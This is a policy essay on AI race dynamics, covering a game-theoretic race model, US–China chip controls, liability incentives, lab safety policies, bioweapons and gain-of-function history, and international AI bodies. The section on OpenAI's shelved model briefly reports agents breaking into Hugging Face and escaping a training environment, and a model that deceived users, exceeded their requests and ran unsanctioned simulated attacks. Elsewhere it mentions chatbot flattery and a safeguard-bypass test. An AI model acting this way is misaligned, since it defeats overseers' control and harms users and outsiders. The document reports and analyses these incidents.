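*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a model to show how rivalry can reduce safety. Each team has a capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest x − s wins. Its project ends in disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

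Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. The rival would then win, but its project would succeed with a probability of only about s − D, so overtaking is worth about s − D to it. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s and the rival values that success at 1 − e. The rival therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

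s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses s = D/e. If D is at least as large as e, it can take every precaution.

With enmity at 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75 percent. With a lead of 0.6, it chooses 0.75, and the chance falls to 25 percent. If the lead stays at 0.2 but enmity falls to 0.4, the chance of disaster drops from 75 to 50 percent, the same reduction as doubling the lead.

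In the paper, both teams have the same level of enmity, but the derivation depends on the rival's enmity because the rival decides whether overtaking the leader is worth the danger. A policy that widens the lead may therefore not help if it also makes the rival more afraid of losing.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is random, between zero and some maximum. If the maximum is low, a team can gain more by skipping precautions than by being skilful. The table applies their formulas with e = 0.8.

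| Teams | Maximum capability | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 63% | 78% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.6 | 85% | 88% | 88% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| 5 | 2 | 50% | 60% | 60% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

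Armstrong and colleagues find that the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because they cannot tell whether they are in a close race. Public rankings of American and Chinese models might therefore make a race more dangerous. But Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, which the teams would need for any agreement to slow down.

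In this highly simplified model, the race happens once and has one winner, only the winner can cause a disaster, and no government regulates the teams. Precautions always slow a team down, although in practice some safety work also makes a product more useful. Because nobody can measure enmity, the percentages show whether the risk rises or falls and are not forecasts for any real race.

### The argument for a large lead

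American officials often argue that the United States can be cautious about AI only if it stays ahead of China. During a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called keeping the lead "of utmost importance" and said he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has said the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

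Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published during the same summit, makes the case in more detail. If Chinese developers are close behind, American and Chinese companies will feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments will hesitate to pass rules that might lose them the race. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. That would give them time to set international norms and more influence over safety in China. Anthropic also fears what the Chinese government would do with the best models, including automated repression and cyberattacks. In the race model, this means Anthropic wants a larger D and has a high e.

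As evidence, Anthropic points out that only three of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government test that used a common technique for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about a Chinese lead, but they do not show that a longer American lead would make American developers more careful.

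Experience so far gives little support for that second claim. American developers have been ahead throughout, yet the federal government still relies on voluntary testing. In the race model, the important lead is over the second-placed team, and the top American developer's closest competitors are also American. A year's lead over China therefore gives a company no extra time to slow down if a domestic rival is only a month behind. The federal government could make the lead over China useful by slowing all American developers together. No federal law requires this, although the draft SAFE AI Act would allow it.

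Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, supports staying ahead in AI but has warned against doing so at the expense of safety, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

### What chip controls have done to the gap

The United States relies mainly on export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to preserve its AI lead over China. These controls have not produced the lead that Anthropic wants. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

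Estimates from 2026 are similar. In July, American and British government testers judged that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about six months behind in cyber capabilities. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who specialised in chips, puts the overall gap at six to eight months in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. In October, Sullivan put it at about six months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be up to nine months. The 2.7 percent difference that Stanford HAI reported in March is between scores on one benchmark, and even a small difference in scores can take months to close.

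The gap might have been smaller without the controls. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), a Brookings researcher's testimony to a congressional committee, says the controls have slowed Chinese developers by making large amounts of computing power harder to get. Supporters argue that the controls would work better if China could not get round them. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and used data illicitly obtained from American models. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

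In November, fifteen security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department to investigate what Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, knew about smuggling, according to *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026). A week later, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported that both companies had Chinese owners. Even perfect policing of sales would not stop Chinese developers from renting chips abroad.

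Washington has also relaxed its controls on chip exports. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. Washington takes a share of the revenue, and the chips must pass through the United States for testing, which makes Beijing worry about tampering. Nvidia had delivered none of them by late May. Still, the approvals suggest that Washington sometimes puts selling chips ahead of keeping the largest possible lead.

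The controls may also reduce American influence later. Chan argues that they pushed China to build its own chip industry. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but Chinese chips made up nearly 41 percent of it in 2025. Anthropic replies that the Chinese government was investing heavily in chips long before the controls, and cites a forecast that Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Both could be right. Chinese suppliers can win much of their home market while falling further behind in total output, because the rest of the world is buying so many American chips.

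### Replies from China and from sceptics

The Fudan University researchers say American policy follows a "binary logic" of keeping dominance and stopping China from catching up. They expect China to welcome talks on AI safety but avoid depending on chips that Washington could cut off. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) reports that Chinese experts see American calls both to slow AI down and to press on as attempts to contain China. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and a poor guide to Chinese opinion. But if the view is widespread, it is an obstacle to any American proposal for a pause, which can look like an attempt to freeze the American lead.

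Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that a large American lead necessarily makes AI safer. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he cites the race model's finding that extra teams can sometimes reduce the danger. But that finding concerns the number of teams, and in the same model a larger lead never makes the leader less safe when both sides know how large it is.

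Ding argues more convincingly that tighter chip controls will undermine the cooperation on safety that Anthropic says it wants. If controls increased both the lead and the rival's enmity by half, their ratio, D/e, would stay the same, and so would the risk. Ding also argues that a lead of a few months may matter less than Anthropic thinks, because technologies such as electricity took decades to transform armies. This comparison is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an army can use a model that finds software flaws without new factories or vehicles.

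Other sceptics question whether the two countries are in the same race. Chan says Chinese policymakers mainly want to use AI in factories, hospitals and public services, not to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost any mental task a person can). Kulacki heard much the same from a Chinese AI expert at a meeting in Tokyo (*China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, 2025). Edelman thinks American politicians partly use the race to justify policies they already favour, although he considers the race a more genuine motive in China.

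If they are right, American officials may be exaggerating what they would lose by slowing down. But some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about building general intelligence. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes the United States and China as racing to build more powerful models while voicing concern about the risks.

### A treaty member that kept building weapons

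In biology, one government's worst suspicions about another turned out to be true. The Soviet Union signed the BWC in 1972 and was one of the three governments that administered its membership, but it then expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that developed weapons under the cover of civilian medical and industrial research. At its height the wider programme employed tens of thousands of people.

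In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a weapons accident but could not demand an inspection. They learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist from its Biopreparat agency defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to end.

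Suspicion of the United States partly explains why the Soviet Union continued its biological weapons programme. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were hiding a similar programme until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has argued that US intelligence encouraged that belief by feeding Moscow false reports through double agents. But Moscow would have had reasons to continue even if it had trusted Washington. The programme gave Soviet generals a weapon that their main rival no longer had, and the treaty banning such weapons made cheating hard to detect.

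### Telling defence from offence

The BWC allows work with dangerous agents for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Scientists who develop a vaccine may need to grow the agent it protects against, and defence planners want to know what an attacker could do. An inspector might find the same agents and equipment in a defensive laboratory as in an offensive one, and so would have to judge the work by the quantities, the documents and the stated purpose.

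Secrecy makes that judgement harder. In September 2001, *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercially available equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same. Officials called both projects defensive, and the factory made only harmless microbes. Some arms control experts thought the bomb broke the BWC, which bans weapons designed to deliver biological agents for hostile purposes. Weeks earlier, the United States had rejected a draft inspection protocol for the treaty, partly because it might expose defence secrets.

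The United States would probably have treated a similar Russian project as evidence of a weapons programme. In 2024 the State Department assessed that both Russia and North Korea had offensive biological weapons programmes. Russia denies having one, and in 2022 it accused the United States of supporting military biological work in Ukraine. United Nations officials said they knew of no such programme there. Both accusations are hard to settle without inspections.

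### Governments that stopped

Governments sometimes end a risky programme despite rivalry with another country. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. No treaty required this, and Nixon did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. The military had destroyed the stocks by 1973.

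Nixon's advisers had concluded that biological weapons were unpredictable and of little use to a country that already had nuclear weapons. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson also argued that they could give poorer countries a cheap means of mass killing, so the United States had more to lose than most if their use became normal. Britain had dropped its own offensive programme in the 1950s, while it was acquiring nuclear weapons.

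The decision helped make the BWC possible, but it did not persuade the Soviet Union to stop. The United States gave up the weapons while its rival built more, and it suffered no known harm as a result, though a war might have changed that. In the race model's terms, American leaders had little enmity in this race because they did not much mind losing it. Today's leaders see frontier AI very differently. They think a lead in it could decide the balance of power, and no existing weapon would make up for losing that lead.

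Governments may still find parts of AI that they can give up. Fear of a rival can also be a reason to stop research, at least when the rival might steal the results, as in the NSA's reported request to pause code-breaking research. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was easy to agree to because neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision.

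## Why companies and scientists continue risky projects

Companies and scientists have rivals, as governments do, but they also have their own reasons to take more risk than the public would choose. A company keeps the profit from a risky project but could pay for only a small part of the damage if the project caused a disaster. A scientist gets the credit for a discovery, while strangers bear most of the danger. Many of the people doing this work also believe it does more good than harm.

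### Who pays for a disaster

Suppose a project would earn a firm $10 billion but has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $20 trillion in damage. Society's expected loss, which is the damage multiplied by its probability, is $20 billion. But the firm cannot lose more than it owns. If that is $500 billion, its expected loss is only $0.5 billion, so it expects to come out $9.5 billion ahead and proceeds.

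This firm would accept any risk below 2 percent, because 2 percent of $500 billion is $10 billion. If the firm's profit is the only benefit, society should refuse any risk above 0.05 percent, a limit 40 times stricter. Customers usually benefit too, and if the project were worth another $15 billion to them, society would gain on average even at a risk of 0.1 percent. So a project with a large externality may still be worth doing, but the public can infer very little about whether it is from the firm's willingness to proceed.

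The same gap limits what the firm would spend on precautions. A safeguard that halved the risk would be worth $10 billion to society but only $0.25 billion to the firm, so the firm would pay at most that much for it.

The table shows how different rules change the firm's decision. It assumes that an insurer charges exactly the expected cost of the cover.

| Rule | Firm's expected cost | Firm's expected result |
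|---|---|---|
| No liability | None | Gain of $10 billion |
| Liability up to everything the firm owns | $0.5 billion | Gain of $9.5 billion |
| The same liability and a certain fine of $1 million | $0.501 billion | Gain of $9.499 billion |
| The same liability and compulsory insurance for a further $2 trillion | $2.5 billion | Gain of $7.5 billion |
| Liability for all the damage, with the means to pay | $20 billion | Loss of $10 billion |

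Liability works well when a firm can afford to pay for the harm it causes. If the damages exceed what the firm can pay, it goes bankrupt and the victims bear the rest. Victims also have to prove what caused the harm, and if they would succeed only half the time, the firm's expected cost is halved.

Insurance helps because the insurer can still pay after the firm has failed, and will probably inspect the firm's precautions before it sets a price. But no insurer could cover the $20 trillion of damage in this example, and nobody has the data to price such a rare event with confidence. American nuclear operators, who must carry insurance by law, share a pool of about $16 billion, less than a thousandth of that amount.

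A regulator can collect a fine before any disaster, while the firm still has money. The fine would have to exceed $9.5 billion to stop this project, or $19 billion if regulators caught only half of violations. The penalties of about $1 million under US state AI laws are far too small for that, but they may still persuade a company to file a report, since filing costs less than the fine.

Real companies can be larger than the one in the example. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a $1 trillion company, but doubling the example firm's wealth would raise its expected loss only to $1 billion. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the firm's managers and their families could die in a global catastrophe, which should make them more careful than the figures suggest. If they go ahead anyway, profit is probably not their only reason.

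### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that promise in a new version of the policy on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) attributed the change partly to the difficulty of measuring danger. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Longer laboratory trials have given ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic added that governments had moved slowly, in a political climate hostile to regulation, and that one company might be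 unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited RAND's judgement that security against top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) itself gives more weight to competition. It warns that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

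Under the February text, Anthropic still commits to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good safeguards. Anthropic could also choose to delay in a close race against at least one careless rival, but it has not promised to, and this is where the race model predicts the most pressure to cut precautions. It now publishes safety goals that it calls "not hard commitments", along with regular risk reports, some of which outsiders will review. Anthropic lists three further revisions of the policy by the end of May.

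Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now doubt that any laboratory's safety commitments are worth much. In Anthropic's defence, it changed the policy openly and before reaching the levels at which the hardest requirements would have applied. But a promise to pause is only valuable if the company keeps it when it has strong reasons to continue. By Anthropic's account, the original policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. If so, withdrawing one of its promises may also influence competitors.

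Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Critics told NPR that going public would test its commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success (McQue, 2026, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*). The day before trading began, opponents published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

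The signers disagree about almost everything else in AI. Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) lists Nobel and Turing prize winners among them, along with Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. Nate Soares, who wants to stop the development of superintelligence, also signed, as did the Center for AI Safety, in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

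Their charge that Anthropic is racing largely matches the company's own description of its situation. Their claim that it "quietly weakened" its pledges is less fair, because the company announced the February change and explained it at length. The share sale came nine months later, so it was at most an indirect cause of the change, though a company that expects to sell shares may think about investors well in advance. Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus acknowledges existential risks. This is only modest evidence of candour, because American law requires companies to tell investors about major risks.

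### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026, though no law required it to. In August it tied the pace of its work to new safeguards, after its agent broke into Hugging Face and it saw early signs that a coming model, Astra, might reach its "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a training environment. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

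On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Ray (2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*), the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

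OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 a day before its developer conference was embarrassing, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company but argues that no private firm should make such a choice. Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business, which trail the leaders, have strong incentives to release their own models despite safety concerns.

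OpenAI kept the underlying model for later versions, so the word "scrapped" overstates what it gave up. The Associated Press called the decision a delay (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*), and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Meanwhile GPT-6 Astra stayed on the market, although British government testers had found that it carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

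Caution may also have been profitable here. Customers do not want a model that deceives them, and Jackson notes that investors had begun to react badly to safety concerns. A self-interested firm might well accept a delay of some weeks as a precaution. Giving up a model that worked perfectly for customers but was dangerous to outsiders would be stronger evidence of restraint.

### Whether stopping alone helps

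OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, think it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI" because of its benefits for science, medicine and national security (OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*). They say they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. They want all laboratories to accept shared limits so that careful ones do not fall behind. Constantin notes that they do not say where the first limit should be or who would check it.

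The argument that a careful firm should keep going depends on whether its risk replaces a rival's or adds to it. Suppose a careful firm's project has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster and a careless rival's has a 0.3 percent chance. If only the first firm to succeed can cause a disaster, and the careful firm would have been first, its withdrawal raises the risk from 0.1 to 0.3 percent. If both firms would succeed and either could cause a disaster, the total risk is about 0.4 percent, and the careful firm's withdrawal lowers it to 0.3 percent.

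The second case looks closer to present conditions, since several companies release comparable models within months of each other and any of these models could cause harm. But as Anthropic points out, a firm that leaves loses its influence on standards and its ability to study the most advanced models. These benefits of staying are real but hard to measure, and the people who estimate them usually work for the firm.

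Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make today's AI possible, rejects the argument. In an October 2026 open letter to researchers at the leading companies, he writes that each American firm believes it must win because only it would use the technology morally (Bengio, 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*). They cannot all be right, and he thinks neither the companies nor the American and Chinese governments are ready to build such systems safely. In September he told the UN Security Council that the companies admit to catastrophic risks but "say they are locked in a race" (Bengio, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

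Bengio accepts that employees have good reasons to stay, particularly access to information and resources. But he thinks safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with getting the next model ready to sell. He asks staff who put safety first to leave. He is also recruiting researchers for LawZero, a non-profit he runs that develops what it considers safer AI.

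Some researchers had already left. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Revkin, 2026, *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*). Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent evaluator. He says competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety, and he thinks Anthropic has avoided a worse incident partly by luck (Benton, 2026, *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*).

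When worried employees leave a company, the problem is the same as when a firm withdraws. Less worried people may replace them, and the company may become less careful. But the departures may also make it harder for the company to hire, and former employees can speak more freely. Nobody has good evidence on which effect is larger.

### The 2011 bird flu papers

For academic biologists, the main reward for a risky experiment is credit rather than money, and most of the credit goes to whoever publishes first. A team that comes second may struggle to publish in a leading journal, which hurts its chances of winning grants and its younger members' chances of getting jobs. A scientist who stops to consider whether an experiment is wise may therefore lose the credit for several years' work to a competitor who goes ahead.

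In 2011, two teams produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but it had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. Fouchier described his result at a conference in September, and the teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

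NIH had funded both Fouchier's and Kawaoka's flu projects, but the main public argument about whether they were wise began only after the teams had their results. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals leave out important details. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in such experiments, which was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year.

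The pause largely removed the risk of losing credit to a rival, because the leading competitors stopped together. The two teams at the centre of the dispute also gave up little, since they had finished their experiments and could still publish them. Scientists might find it much harder to agree on a pause when one team thinks it is about to make a discovery first.

A meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The American board then reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, a member who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had organised the meeting to favour publication. Both papers appeared by the end of June. In January 2013 the researchers ended their pause in countries that had settled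 the conditions for the work.

### What the experiments were worth

Fouchier, Kawaoka and their supporters argued that the experiments helped health officials recognise dangerous changes in bird flu viruses, so that they could watch an outbreak more closely or choose strains for trial vaccines. The results also countered some scientists' doubts that H5N1 could ever spread through the air between mammals. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention included findings from such studies in a list of genetic changes it uses for surveillance.

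Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani replied in 2014 that the same change can have different effects in different strains, that surveillance was too patchy to use the findings well, and that safer studies could answer many of the same questions. No licensed vaccine is known to have come directly from the 2011 experiments, although better warning of a pandemic could be valuable even without a vaccine.

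Scientists' estimates of the danger differed by a factor of more than three million. Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby calculated in 2014 that a laboratory working on a virulent, transmissible flu virus had a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance each year of starting a pandemic. Fouchier, who made different assumptions about his laboratory's precautions, estimated that his own work would start one less than once in 33 billion years. A funding agency would approve almost anything if it relied on Fouchier's estimate, but very little if it relied on Lipsitch and Inglesby's.

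During the funding pause that began in 2014, Gryphon Scientific assessed the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research for the American government. It found that the research had some benefits for surveillance and vaccine planning, but that officials were limited in how well they could use genetic findings to predict a virus's behaviour. The biosecurity board concluded in 2016 that most such research did not need extra oversight, that a small subset did, and that some studies should not happen at all. These findings supported the scientists' defence of their field but did not settle whether the 2011 experiments had been worth the risk.

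### Profit, credit and belief

The motives behind these decisions are hard to separate because they often lead to the same action. A company's managers may want the profit from a model and also believe that it will cure diseases. One way to tell the motives apart is to ask what would make someone stop. A person who cares mainly about profit would probably stop if the firm had to pay for the harm. A scientist who mainly wants credit would probably accept a pause that also applied to competitors. Someone who expects a great benefit may want to continue in both cases, because they believe people will die with every month of delay.

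People's personal stake in their work can influence what they sincerely believe about its risks. Bengio says he spent years playing down colleagues' warnings because he loved his work, and calls this motivated reasoning. He was a university professor for most of that time, so moving frontier research out of companies would not by itself prevent such reasoning.

Some people also continue despite believing in the danger. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that after Coxon resigned, key employees who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Coxon describes a mood there in which staff accept the race as inevitable and try to make their own part of it as safe as they can. Larger fines would not change these employees' minds, but a credible agreement that slowed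 every company might, because they would no longer have reason to think the race will continue without them.

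## What international bodies for AI can do today

Slowing every company at once would take an agreement between governments and a way to check that they comply. Several international bodies discuss AI, publish evidence about it or help governments test it, but none can inspect a developer or stop a project. The one treaty written for AI has wide exemptions for security and for unreleased models. In 2026 the United States and China resumed official talks about AI risks and agreed to warn each other of serious incidents, though they have not said publicly what counts as one.

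### The UN's panel and its dialogue

In August 2025, a UN General Assembly resolution set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss it. Both deal only with non-military AI. A separate group of government experts has been discussing a treaty on autonomous weapons for years.

The panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations (2026). The General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Members serve three years in a personal capacity and summarise existing research each year. They cannot require a company or a government to hand over data, so the panel has no special access to information about models that developers keep private.

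*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the preliminary report that the panel released on 1 July. The panel found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. It also found that the software tasks AI agents can handle are doubling in size every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. The report documented links between chatbots' tendency to flatter users and severe harm to mental health.

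Over 12 months, the tasks would grow about threefold at the slower rate and eightfold at the faster one, so an annual report quickly becomes outdated. The panel will publish shorter briefs between reports, but the topics announced so far are the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

The Independent Scientific Panel warned that policymakers who wait for clear evidence may find it is too late to act, according to the United Nations. Its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. But at the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "Do not wait" (United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026)).

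The Global Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 UN members could take part, alongside companies, researchers and campaign groups. The Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules. A second session will take place in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly has not authorised any after that, so the panel could outlast the forum it reports to.

Guterres gave the Dialogue four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency (IISD, 2026). Governments would probably have ordered them differently, since they were the only group that ranked capacity-building (help with skills, equipment and institutions) first in the 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Most other groups put safety first. Few governments have a frontier developer in their country, and many reasonably worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about slowing it down. The Dialogue is therefore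 unlikely to produce strict safety rules, even without American objections.

The United States sent a White House science adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced several initiatives in Geneva, including a child safety pledge and a Global Fund for AI. He is stepping down after a decade in office, and *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that much depends on how far his successor pursues these initiatives.

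### From Bletchley to New Delhi

A separate series of summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They also backed an international scientific report on AI safety, which Yoshua Bengio has led.

In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including one Chinese developer, promised to publish safety frameworks and to stop developing or releasing a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. The EU and the three American states now legally require large developers to have such frameworks, but the promise to stop has not become law.

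The later summits had broader agendas, and more governments signed as the commitments became weaker. By the Paris summit in February 2025, the word "safety" had gone from the title. About 60 countries signed a statement there on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. In New Delhi a year later, about 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a text mostly about spreading the benefits of AI.

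The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has a voluntary reporting framework called the Hiroshima AI Process, under which developers describe how they manage risks. Officials updated it in May 2026. G7 leaders met executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies at their June summit in Évian, France, but did not mention the process in any of the texts they adopted.

### Institutes that can test but not insist

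The network of national AI safety institutes is the closest thing to an international technical inspectorate. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

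The network's members compare testing methods and sometimes test the same model together to see how much the results depend on the language or procedure. This is useful groundwork for verification, because two governments could not enforce a shared limit on dangerous capabilities if their tests gave different results. But the network has no right to see any model, so each member relies on what developers agree to show it. The American centre, CAISI, made voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

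China is not a member. American and British testers have still examined Chinese models, because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, but the testers can do this only after release.

### A treaty with room for the riskiest work

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Britain, the EU and the United States were among the first to sign, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025. The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, including three by Council members, and had not reached that number by the end of 2025. The United States signed under President Biden but has not ratified it. China has not signed.

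Countries that join must make sure AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks and give people a way to challenge serious harm. The obligations apply fully to public bodies. For companies, each government can either apply the treaty's terms or take "other appropriate measures". Governments report their progress to a conference of the parties, which cannot fine or inspect anyone.

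The treaty has three exemptions that matter for frontier AI. It does not cover national defence. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although they must still respect international law. The treaty also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy. Together these exemptions remove much military and intelligence work, as well as most of the months a company spends training and studying a new model. The treaty would have attracted fewer signatures without them, but it was never likely to restrain a race between laboratories.

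### Two clubs, one in Shanghai and one in Washington

China has promoted its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South, at the same conference. That would match the 29 signatories if China is one of them.

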